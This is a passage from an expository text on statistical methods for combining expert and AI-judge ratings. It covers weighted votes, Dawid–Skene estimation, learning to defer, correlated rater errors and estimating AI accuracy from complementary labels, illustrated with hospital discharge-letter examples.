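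*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no rule is more accurate than a suitably weighted majority vote if the raters err independently and their accuracies are known. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so her approval counts toward rejection.

Weighting doesn't always let the best rater overrule the others. If the specialist were right 80% of the time and each generalist 70%, her weight would be 1.39 and the two generalists' weights would total 1.69. They should then outvote her when they both disagree with her, so the best rule available is an ordinary majority vote, which is right 82.6% of the time.

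In practice, the formula must also account for how often the AI's letters are good and how sure the hospital needs to be before sending one. If 95% of the letters are good, the sum should start at 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, instead of zero. A rejection by the specialist alone would then leave a 68% chance that the letter is good, which the hospital might reasonably consider too low to send it.

The other adjustment is for raters with different thresholds, such as the strict and lenient raters who were each right about 80 of 100 outputs. The strict rater approved 70% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by 7. The lenient rater approved 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, so their approval multiplies the odds by only 3. A rejection divides the odds by 3 if it comes from the strict rater and by 7 if it comes from the lenient one.

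For numerical scores, the earlier rule for weighing an adviser's estimate extends to any number of raters. Each rater's weight is proportional to one divided by the square of their typical error. Suppose one rater has a typical error of 1 point and two others each have a typical error of 2 points. A plain average of the three has a typical error of 1 point, no better than the best rater alone, while the weighted average has a typical error of about 0.8 points.

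All this assumes that the hospital knows how accurate its raters are. If a rater gets five out of five test cases right, her estimated accuracy is 100%, her weight is infinite and nobody can outvote her. For raters with few test cases, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. But this gives an outstanding expert too little weight. Five raters with 60% accuracy could outvote one with 99%, when it should take twelve.

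### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Patterns of agreement among raters can help measure their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Accurate raters tend to agree with each other because they are all close to the truth.

Suppose each rater is equally accurate on good and bad letters and the raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. Define a rater's *edge* as 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If a is the share of letters on which two raters agree, then

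**2a − 1 = (one rater's edge) × (the other's edge)**

The hospital can work out the specialist's accuracy from how often the raters agree, without knowing which letters are good. She agrees with each generalist on 58% of letters, and the generalists agree with each other on 52%, so the products of each pair's edges are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two products that involve the specialist and dividing by the third gives the square of her edge, 0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%.

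The method needs at least three raters, because two raters provide only one agreement rate from which to estimate two unknown accuracies. It also needs many letters if some raters are weak. With 1,000 letters, chance alone typically shifts the agreement rate between two raters by about 1.6 percentage points, so the generalists' 52% would be hard to tell from the 50% that two guessers would produce.

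### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often observers make errors in patients' records when the true answer is unavailable. Their algorithm allows more than two possible answers and gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each verdict for each true answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, the table can be summarized by the shares of good and bad outputs that the rater approves.

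The algorithm starts with a guess at the right answers and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. It repeats these two steps, using each estimate to improve the other.

Suppose the specialist and the two generalists judge 1,000 letters, half of them good, and their verdicts occur in exactly the proportions we would expect from their accuracies. The hospital has the verdicts but doesn't know which letters are good or which doctor is the most accurate. One full round goes as follows:

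1. **Guess the answers.** Take the majority verdict on each letter. This labels 500 letters good and 500 bad.
2. **Estimate the error rates.** Compare each doctor with those labels. The specialist approved 410 of the 500 "good" letters (82%) and 90 of the 500 "bad" ones (18%). Each generalist approved 380 of the "good" letters (76%) and 120 of the "bad" ones (24%).
3. **Update the answers.** For each letter, calculate how likely its verdicts would be if it were good and if it were bad. Take a letter that only the specialist approved. If it is good, the probability of these verdicts is 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.047. If it is bad, the probability is 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.104. Half of all letters are labelled good, so the chance that this one is good is 0.047 ÷ (0.047 + 0.104), or 31%.
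4. **Repeat from step 2.** The letter now counts as 0.31 of a good letter and 0.69 of a bad one. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

| Specialist | Generalists | Letters | Starting label | Chance it is good after one round | Chance it is good at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Both approve | 170 | Good | 98% | 95% |
| Approves | One approves | 240 | Good | 82% | 90% |
| Approves | Both reject | 90 | Bad | 31% | 80% |
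| Rejects | Both approve | 90 | Good | 69% | 20% |
| Rejects | One approves | 240 | Bad | 18% | 10% |
| Rejects | Both reject | 170 | Bad | 2% | 5% |

Under the starting labels, the specialist is wrong whenever both generalists disagree with her. After one round this is no longer certain, and in the sixth round, letters that only she approved become more likely to be good than bad. The estimated accuracies take a few hundred rounds to settle at 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though a modern computer would finish this example almost instantly.

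Real verdicts would not match the expected proportions so closely, and with a few dozen letters the estimates could be far off. The algorithm also assumes that each rater has one error rate for all good letters and another for all bad ones. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in several ways.

### Adding the difficulty of the case

In *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues gave each case its own difficulty. In their model, the log-odds that a rater is right are the rater's skill multiplied by the easiness of the case. A rater with a skill of 1 is right 95% of the time on a case with an easiness of 3, but only 60% of the time on a case with an easiness of 0.4. The algorithm estimates skill, easiness and the right answers together.

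Difficulty matters because easy cases make weak raters look good. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images. All the raters were right about the easy half. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. The majority verdict was wrong for 11.2% of images, the Dawid–Skene algorithm for 8.4% and their own model for 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but a majority of such a group would almost never err, so the ratio was presumably the other way round.

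Without a measure of difficulty, bad raters get too much weight on hard images. Over all images, a bad rater is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%. With log-odds weights based on those averages, about three bad raters count as much as one good one. On the hard images, where the weights matter, it should take about 18 bad raters to equal one good one.

The researchers also tested the model on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 online workers sorted into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. Two certified experts provided the reference labels. The model matched the experts' labels on 78% of photographs, and the workers' majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile social would have matched them on 64%.

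### Adding individual strengths and thresholds

A single difficulty score treats a kidney letter as hard for everyone, including kidney specialists. It also leaves out differences in how strong an impression raters need before saying yes. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) addresses both problems with a model that describes each case by several hidden attributes, and each rater by how much weight she gives each attribute, how noisy her impressions are and her threshold for saying yes.

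Welinder and colleagues asked online workers whether 240 photographs showed a duck, and got 40 answers for each. Some workers counted only ducks, some also counted grebes, and some counted both grebes and geese. Welinder and colleagues' model identified these three groups from the yes-or-no answers alone. It was right about 75.4% of the photographs, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues' model was right about 60.4%, barely better than answering "no duck" every time (58.3%). Their model cannot represent a rater with a low threshold for saying yes, and Welinder and colleagues found in simulations that it does worse than a majority vote when raters' thresholds vary a lot.

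They suggest using such a model to find "schools of thought" among raters. Which birds are ducks is a matter of biological fact, but when experts hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, the model can be used to identify the groups but not to determine which one a hospital should follow.

### Using what is known about the case

The duck model has to infer a case's attributes from the answers, but often the attributes are already on record. A hospital knows whether a letter is about the heart or the kidneys, how long it is and which drugs it mentions. In *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (2013), Yan, Rosales and colleagues estimate each rater's accuracy as a function of such features, developing an idea from their *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010). At the same time, they train a program to predict the right answer from the features. This lets them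 estimate each rater's accuracy even on cases that nobody has rated.

The cardiologist and the kidney specialist are each right about 95% of letters in their own field and 65% in the other's. Weighting them by their overall averages would count them equally. Weighting them by their accuracy in each subject gives the cardiologist 2.94 on a heart letter and her colleague 0.62, so her verdict is used when they disagree. Her colleague's verdict still affects how sure the hospital can be, because she is right 97% of the time when they agree about a heart letter and 91% when they disagree.

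Later researchers replaced Yan and colleagues' simple formula with neural networks. In *Learning from Multiple Annotators by Incorporating Instance Features*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 1,000 photographs of places, each labelled by two or three online workers on average. At the end of training, it correctly classified 84.6% of 1,688 other photographs, compared with 80.0% for a classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels and 77.1% for one trained on majority labels. It beat the best competing method by only 1.3 percentage points.

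More detailed models need far more data. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, point out that a separate confusion matrix for every combination of rater and case has more unknowns than there are ratings. With 1,000 letters, three ratings each and two possible verdicts, the hospital would have to estimate 12,000 matrix entries from 3,000 verdicts. To make estimation possible, they assume that similar raters make similar mistakes. Any such model needs an assumption of this kind, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well that assumption holds.

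| What the model estimates | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Each rater's error rates | At least three raters with many cases in common |
| Error rates and case difficulty | Enough raters per case to tell a hard case from a few weak raters |
| Individual strengths and thresholds | Many verdicts per case and per rater |
| Accuracy that depends on the case's features | A record of the features, and verdicts from each rater on every important kind of case |

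Most expert evaluations of AI output would not easily meet the later requirements. In the physicians' ratings that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, 94% of cases had only two raters, which makes it very hard to tell a difficult case from a careless rater.

### Weighting by performance on test questions

Another approach is to test the raters directly. The American mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as how far the sea will rise as ice sheets melt. The experts answer the questions of interest and about ten or more others from their field whose true answers the organisers already know or soon will.

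For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organisers then calculate two scores. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the true values fit the expert's stated probabilities. If half of them fall outside her 90% ranges, her score will be very low. *Informativeness* is higher for narrower ranges, since a range as wide as zero to a hundred metres of sea-level rise would easily contain the truth but be of little use. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores.

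Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy, though most panels had at least one who did. The researchers weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of the test questions, then used the rest to compare this weighting with equal weights. The performance-weighted panel had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies.

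That result depends on how one values the two parts of the score. The weighted panels were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54 on average) but scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. The comparison also uses the same kind of score that determines the weights, and Cooke is assessing his own method.

A different test gives stronger evidence that experts really differ. The researchers shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which would make little difference if good scores were due to luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck would produce that result in only two or three studies.

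Ten questions are still too few to determine an individual's weight precisely. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of the possible splits of the questions. For seven of them, it ranged from none of the total weight to all of it, depending on which questions the researchers used. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane also describe the method as fairly demanding to carry out.

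A hospital could apply the same idea by mixing letters with known errors into each doctor's pile. This has an advantage over the Dawid–Skene algorithm because a doctor earns weight by being right, even if all her colleagues disagree. But the test letters need to resemble the real ones. If they are all about hearts, the cardiologist will earn a high weight that she doesn't deserve on letters about kidneys.

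### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes there are no test questions and only one case to decide. For this situation, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, suggest asking each person what the answer is and what share of the others will give each answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and realise that many people will get it wrong. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets fewer votes than "yes" but more than people predicted on average. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help with this question, because people on both sides were about equally confident.

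The same could happen with an AI-written letter that recommends an unusual but correct dose. Suppose 65% of a large group of doctors reject the letter and expect 85% of the group to do the same. The other 35% know about the new guideline and approve the letter, but expect 70% of the group to reject it. On average, the doctors predict that about 80% will reject the letter. Only 65% do, so approval is the surprisingly popular answer.

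Prelec and colleagues proved that the method finds the best answer given the available evidence, if people reason ideally and there are enough of them. In tests on 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. They also asked dermatologists whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and the method's answers matched the truth more closely than a majority vote did.

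The method was particularly useful for valuing art. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional allowed for the fact that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted this fact once per person. The label effect can cause the same problem when each rater separately adjusts for an AI's poor record.

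The method depends on some people having better information and knowing that others lack it. If every doctor learned the old dose and expects the others to agree, the correct dose won't get more votes than predicted. Raters could also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions.

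### When raters share their mistakes

Most of these methods assume that raters err independently once we account for the right answer and the features in the model. Real raters often make the same mistakes. In *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, Chu, Ma and Wang (2021) found that 61% of the people who labelled one set of photographs mislabelled streets as "inside city", and 64% of those who labelled a set of music clips mistook metal for rock.

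Shared mistakes reduce the value of extra raters. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of r, their average is about as precise as that of

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

independent raters. With nine raters and a correlation of 0.44, this is about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for nine language models that served as judges. Picking the best judge from each of seven model families did not help, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Dawid–Skene algorithm was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less than a simple majority (72.0%). When judges often make the same mistake, the algorithm can take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

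Researchers can model some of this dependence. Chu and colleagues estimate one set of confusions that all raters share and another for each individual. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes how to estimate the links between AI judges, which may share training data and prompts. Herde, Huseljic and Sick (2023), in *Multi-annotator Deep Learning*, give less weight to groups of raters with similar patterns of answers, so that a large group of novices can't easily outvote a few professionals. These methods help when a shared mistake affects only some raters or only some cases.

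### A bias that everyone shares

The letter in the earlier example deserves a 7 but loses half a point from every rater because of its AI label. The average of nine such ratings will typically have a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 7.5, which is wide but includes the right answer. With 100 raters, the interval narrows to between 6.2 and 6.8. The hospital then has a much more precise estimate, but the interval excludes the true score of 7.

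No analysis of these ratings alone can correct a bias that all the raters share. Raters who take half a point off a letter that deserves a 7 produce the same scores as unbiased raters who judge a letter that deserves a 6.5, so an algorithm that has only the scores can't distinguish the two situations, however many scores there are. *AGORA* (2026), which presents a method for combining scores from AI judges of uneven reliability, acknowledges that the combined score inherits any bias common to all the judges.

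Yes-or-no verdicts are ambiguous in an even more basic way. The specialist's and generalists' verdicts would be just as likely if their accuracies were 10%, 40% and 40% and every estimated answer were reversed. The Dawid–Skene algorithm settles on the interpretation with the higher accuracies because it starts from the majority verdict. This is usually sensible, but it relies on the assumption that most raters are mostly right.

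The assumption disadvantages a dissenter who is correct. Suppose ten doctors judge 100 AI-written letters. Fifty are clearly good, 20 are good but a little clumsy, and 30 are bad. Nine doctors distrust AI and reject the clumsy letters along with the bad ones. The tenth ignores the AI label and approves the clumsy letters. The doctors make no other mistakes.

| | Actual accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
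|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine biased doctors | 80% | 100% |
| The unbiased doctor | 100% | 80% |

The algorithm labels the clumsy letters bad because nine of the ten doctors rejected them. It then estimates that the tenth doctor approves 40% of bad letters and gives her ratings less weight. If the hospital used scores instead and adjusted for severity by comparing each doctor with the rest, she would look half a point too lenient, and the adjustment would remove the only unbiased scores.

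Some systems would also stop asking her. Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012), in *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds*, rate people by how often they agree with the group's weighted vote, then consult the two with the highest ratings and one at random before deciding whether to ask anyone else. This works well for their purpose of predicting the majority's opinion without asking everyone, but it would be a poor way to find the truth when the majority is biased. People who choose experts may do something similar. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert.

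### Information from outside the ratings

To find a shared bias, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't come from the raters' opinions. It could check the 20 disputed letters against patient records and current guidelines. If the letters are correct, the tenth doctor's estimated accuracy rises to 100% and the others' falls to 80%. Whitehill and colleagues' model can use such results by fixing the known answers and estimating the rest.

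Checking only disputed cases takes less work, but it can't reveal mistakes that all ten doctors make. To find those, the hospital needs to check a random sample of all the letters. Suppose the panel of nine gives 1,000 letters an average score of 6.5, and the hospital can establish the true quality of 50 chosen at random. If these 50 deserve an average of 7 and the panel gave them 6.5, the hospital should add half a point to the panel's overall average, which corrects for any severity the raters share. If each rater's random errors are about 1.5 points, 50 letters let the hospital estimate the panel's bias to within about 0.14 points. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) covers several methods that combine many imperfect ratings from AI judges with a small number of true answers in this way.

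A correction estimated from one kind of case may not apply to another. If the hospital can verify only letters about simple prescriptions, it won't learn whether doctors are harsher on AI letters about complicated illnesses, where they have less to check and may rely more on the label.

Some qualities, such as how kind a letter sounds, have no true score. The hospital can still measure the label effect with a label-swap experiment, which doesn't require one. The experiment would not reveal a bias that affects human and AI letters equally, such as the raters' shared taste for long sentences. A second panel from the same profession might not reveal it either, but patients could say whether they understood the letters.

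## Giving each case to an expert who can judge it

Asking nine doctors about every letter costs nine times as much as asking one. A hospital that knows what each doctor is good at can instead send each letter to one doctor who will probably judge it correctly, which researchers call *routing*. Sending heart letters to doctor A and kidney letters to doctor B raised accuracy from 80% to 95% in a simplified example, but real letters often involve several fields, and doctor A may not have time for every heart letter.

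### Predicting who will be right

To estimate an expert's chance of being right on a new case, researchers start from past cases with known answers. For each one, they record its features, who judged it and whether the verdict was right. They then train a program to predict from the features and the expert's identity whether a verdict will be right.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, train one such program for a whole team. It can learn from one expert's mistakes which cases the others will also find hard, and it needs only one expert's verdict per training case. Earlier methods for teams usually assumed that every expert had judged every training case, which is rarely true.

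The hospital must then decide which doctor judges each letter, and the most accurate doctor for a letter is not always the right choice. Suppose doctor C correctly judges 95% of heart letters and 90% of kidney letters, while doctor D correctly judges 90% of heart letters and 60% of kidney letters. There are 50 letters of each kind, and each doctor has time for 50.

| Assignment | Correct verdicts by C | Correct verdicts by D | Total out of 100 |
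|---|---|---|---|
| C reads heart letters, D reads kidney letters | 47.5 | 30 | 77.5 |
| Each reads half of each kind | 46.25 | 37.5 | 83.75 |
| C reads kidney letters, D reads heart letters | 45 | 45 | 90 |

C is better at heart letters than at kidney letters, but she should read only kidney letters, because D is a poor substitute for her there. To find such assignments, Alves and colleagues assign a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, within each expert's limit. They also consider that some errors are worse than others. For a bank, approving a fraudulent application may be much worse than rejecting an honest one.

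They tested the method on applications to open bank accounts, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it was significantly better than sending each case to the highest-rated analyst who still had time. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. The simulated analysts made errors according to a formula based on the features of each case, and real analysts may be less predictable.

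Routing can also make good experts look worse than they are. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her accuracy will fall, and a manager who compares raw accuracy may conclude that her skills have declined. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which makes it possible to compare analysts fairly and see whether anyone's skills have changed.

### Letting the AI keep some cases

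An AI can also answer some cases itself and pass the rest to experts, an approach known as *learning to defer*. To make the fewest errors, it should pass on a case when some expert is more likely to be right than it is. The AI's own uncertainty is not enough to decide this, because a case that is hard for the AI may be even harder for the experts. Agarwal and colleagues used similar reasoning to calculate which X-rays to leave to radiologists.

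Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, extended the approach from one expert to several. They train a classifier, which answers the question, together with a deferrer, which weights the classifier and each expert according to the case. The system's answer is the weighted vote. Training requires past cases with both the right answers and the experts' verdicts, and it gives more weight to experts who were right on similar cases.

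If those "right" answers come from a panel or from the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the deferrer will learn their mistakes too.

Training the programs together lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the experts can't handle better. In a simulation, Keswani and colleagues created three groups of cases. The classifier was too simple to master more than one group, and each of two simulated experts knew one of the others. A classifier trained alone was right 67% of the time, while the combined system was always right. Alves and colleagues train the programs separately because, they argue, this specialisation leaves the classifier weak on the cases it usually passes on, which is a problem when experts are away.

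Keswani and colleagues also tested their system with 170 online workers, who judged whether Twitter posts were offensive. About ten workers judged each of 1,471 posts. The workers' individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average worker | 77% |
| Classifier alone | 78% |
| Classifier and weighted workers | 85% |
| Majority of about ten workers | 87% |

The system improved on the classifier, but a simple majority vote did at least as well. Routing should also reduce the number of people consulted, but when the system had to choose a limited committee, it needed about 60 members to match the classifier alone. Each worker had judged only 50 to 100 posts, and Keswani and colleagues think this made it hard to tell who was good at what.

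### When more experts make the system worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that common training methods produce less accurate systems as the team of experts grows, even though a system can always ignore an added expert.

These methods train one program to choose among all the possible answers and experts it could ask. For each training case, they reward choosing the right answer and choosing each expert who gave it. When there are many good experts, most of the reward goes to asking one of them, and the program learns less about how to answer the question itself.

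Suppose the evidence in an image makes one label 80% likely and another 20% likely, a gap of 60 percentage points. With eight experts who are each right 90% of the time, training in effect divides both figures by 1 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.2. The gap shrinks to about 7 points, so the program can more easily confuse the labels.

Liu and colleagues solve this by rewarding only one expert per case, the one the program already rates highest among those who were right. The divisor can then never exceed 2, so the gap in this example stays at 30 points or more. They tested the method on two image datasets with real human annotators.

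| Dataset and training method | Error rate with two experts | Error rate with eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| MiceBone, standard | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| MiceBone, one expert rewarded | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| Chaoyang, standard | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Chaoyang, one expert rewarded | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The new method doesn't always reverse the trend. With another standard training formula, its error rate on Chaoyang rose from 1.2% to 2.0% as the team grew, though the standard method's error rate rose more, from 1.3% to 3.4%. Each figure averages only three runs.

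### Weighting every expert by the case

A system can also ask all the experts and weight their answers differently for each case. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, do this with a program that takes the text of the question as well as the experts' answers. It weights each answer by how much the combined verdict would change without it.

The "experts" in their test were all one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instructed to act as a specialist in medicine, physics or computer science. It answered multiple-choice questions from those fields.

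| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One specialist at random | 62.6% |
| Fixed weights | 66.5% |
| Weights that depend on the question | 66.5% |
| The specialist whose field matches the question | 67.2% |

Adapting the weights to each question made no difference to accuracy here. Another version of the method was better calibrated than the alternatives but was right only 64.8% of the time. Telling a model to act as a physicist doesn't teach it physics, so these specialists may have differed too little for the weights to matter. Tenali and colleagues suggest combining human and AI experts in future work.

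### Too few labels and changing conditions

A hospital needs more past verdicts to compare its doctors when they differ less in accuracy. If one doctor judges 95% of kidney letters correctly and another judges 65% correctly, the hospital needs about 25 verdicts on kidney letters from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 85% and 80%, it needs about 900 from each for the same chance.

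A system can need fewer verdicts from each new expert if it first learns from many experts how their strengths tend to vary, then uses a few verdicts to estimate the new expert's strengths. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) took this approach in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* and quickly came close to the accuracy of a system that had every expert's verdict on every training image. But their ten experts were simulated, and in the tests with ten kinds of image, each expert was always right about eight kinds and always wrong about the other two. A couple of examples of each kind are enough to reveal such a profile, but not to tell whether a doctor is right 80% or 85% of the time.

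Routing can also fail when new cases differ from those used in training. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that adding noise or blur to test images made learned deferral more sensitive to its settings. Lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes led a system to defer less. Some systems also deferred images they had classified correctly and kept ones they had got wrong.

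An expert's performance can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's own system takes into account the time and the expert's recent record. In a test that replayed the real answers of three people who had sorted images, it was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be chance. The system had learned each person's pattern of decline from the same session used in the test, so its advantage might be smaller on another day.

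The system can measure an expert's performance only when it consults her. If it stops sending letters to a tired doctor, it can't detect when she has recovered. It has the same problem with the AI, since nobody checks the AI's answers once the system accepts them.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) deal with this by assuming that the AI's accuracy is near the lowest value consistent with the evidence so far. The system therefore sends many cases to experts at first, and fewer as evidence of the AI's accuracy accumulates. It also accounts for the length of the queue. Suppose a wrong letter costs a hospital $200, and a doctor's check costs $20 plus $10 for the delay to other letters. A check is then worthwhile if the AI's chance of error is above 15%. If a long queue raises the cost of delay to $40, the threshold rises to 30%. The method assumes that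 experts are always right, so it would need changes before a hospital could use it with doctors like A and B.

### Questions that no single expert can answer

Routing requires at least one expert who can judge the case. Suppose an AI must determine whether a patient's symptoms come from a disease of the heart, kidneys, lungs or nerves. Perhaps no doctor knows all four fields well enough to give the answer, but a cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease.

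Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers. Each of the K possible answers to a question belongs to one specialist. The procedure is:

1. Choose one of the K specialists at random for each question.
2. Ask only whether the answer belongs to that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says yes, record the right answer. This is an *ordinary label*.
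4. If the specialist says no, record that option as ruled out. This is a *complementary label*.
5. Compare the AI's answers with both kinds of label.

With four options, about a quarter of the questions get an ordinary label and the rest get a complementary one. The specialist doesn't need to see the AI's answer, so neither an AI label nor automation bias can influence the verdict.

An AI that avoids the ruled-out option may still be wrong, so the share of cases in which it does so, q, is higher than its accuracy, A. If the AI is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The specialist was chosen at random, so each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, and the AI avoids it with probability (K − 2) ÷ (K − 1). Therefore

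**q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2) ÷ (K − 1)**

Solving for A gives

**A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)**

With four options and q = 0.90, the estimate is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70. The specialists catch one in three of the AI's errors on average, so if they catch errors in 10% of cases, the AI must be wrong in about 30%.

Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies random error. To get an estimate as precise as one from a single ordinary label, the hospital needs

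**1 + (K − 2) ÷ A**

complementary labels. With four options and an accuracy of 0.70, that is about 3.9. If 1,000 questions produce 250 ordinary labels and 750 complementary ones, the two sets together are worth about 444 ordinary labels, provided the hospital gives more weight to the more precise estimate. With few labels the estimate can even be negative, as when the AI avoids the ruled-out option in only 60% of cases.

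### Tests of the method

Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from existing answer keys instead of using human specialists, so their experiments test the statistical method but not whether real specialists can do the task. The researchers first estimated the accuracy of small OpenAI models on multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Full answer key | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Both kinds combined |
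|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |

The figures after ± are typical standard errors for one run. The estimates from samples used 300 labels of one kind, or 120 for GPQA, and the combined estimates added K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary label. Estimates from complementary labels alone were reasonable on average but much less precise, especially on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options.

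The problem was worse when a model had to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese company belonged to from its financial report. The model was right only about 20% of the time, and at that accuracy it takes about 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label. On the original set of 496 reports, complementary labels gave an almost useless accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points.

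Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI systems. They ran two programs that search for better ways to organise a language model's work, such as having it check its answer or combine several attempts. The programs usually score each design by its accuracy on questions with known answers. When they scored designs with complementary labels instead, they found some that beat standard hand-made ones on science, mathematics and medical questions.

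The researchers tried both q and the corrected accuracy as scores and reported whichever worked better, which somewhat favours their method. With a fixed number of options, both scores rank designs in the same order when computed from the same labels, so any difference in the results must come from how the search programs use the size of the scores, or from chance.

### What the method assumes

The estimate is accurate only if specialists recognise every case in their own field. Suppose each of four specialists wrongly says no to 10% of the cases in their field but never says yes to anyone else's. About 3% of the complementary labels would then rule out the right answer. The estimated accuracy of an AI that is right 70% of the time would fall to about 64%, and even a perfect AI would score only about 90%. This is a serious weakness in a method meant for AI systems that surpass human experts,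 because the method counts the AI as wrong when it recognises a heart disease that the cardiologist missed.

Specialists must also recognise which cases fall outside their field. If each specialist claims 5% of the cases that belong to others, about 13% of the "ordinary" labels will be wrong. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure, and point to existing methods for noisy complementary labels.

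Having one specialist for each option is realistic for some questions about diagnosis or industry, but not for most multiple-choice tests. For example, nobody specialises in a particular numerical answer to a mathematics problem. Even in medicine, fields overlap. If kidney disease has caused a patient's heart failure, the cardiologist and the kidney specialist could both reasonably say that their own option is correct.

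Choosing the specialist at random is just as important, and it conflicts with routing. A hospital would ask about the most plausible disease first, but the AI's wrong answers also tend to be plausible diseases. If the specialists then caught 60% of the AI's errors instead of a third, q would be 0.82 and the estimated accuracy 46%, although the true accuracy is still 70%. Letting specialists skip cases they are unsure about could also distort the estimate, because the remaining cases would probably be easier.

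Finally, each question must have exactly one right answer among the options. If the patient has a disease that isn't listed, every specialist should say no and the AI will be wrong whichever option it picks. But it would still avoid the ruled-out option three times out of four, so the formula would give it an accuracy of 25% on such cases. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended problems into a choice, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a fault could come from their part. That wouldn't work for a discharge letter, which can contain a wrong heart dose and a wrong kidney dose at once.

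## Designing a fair rating study

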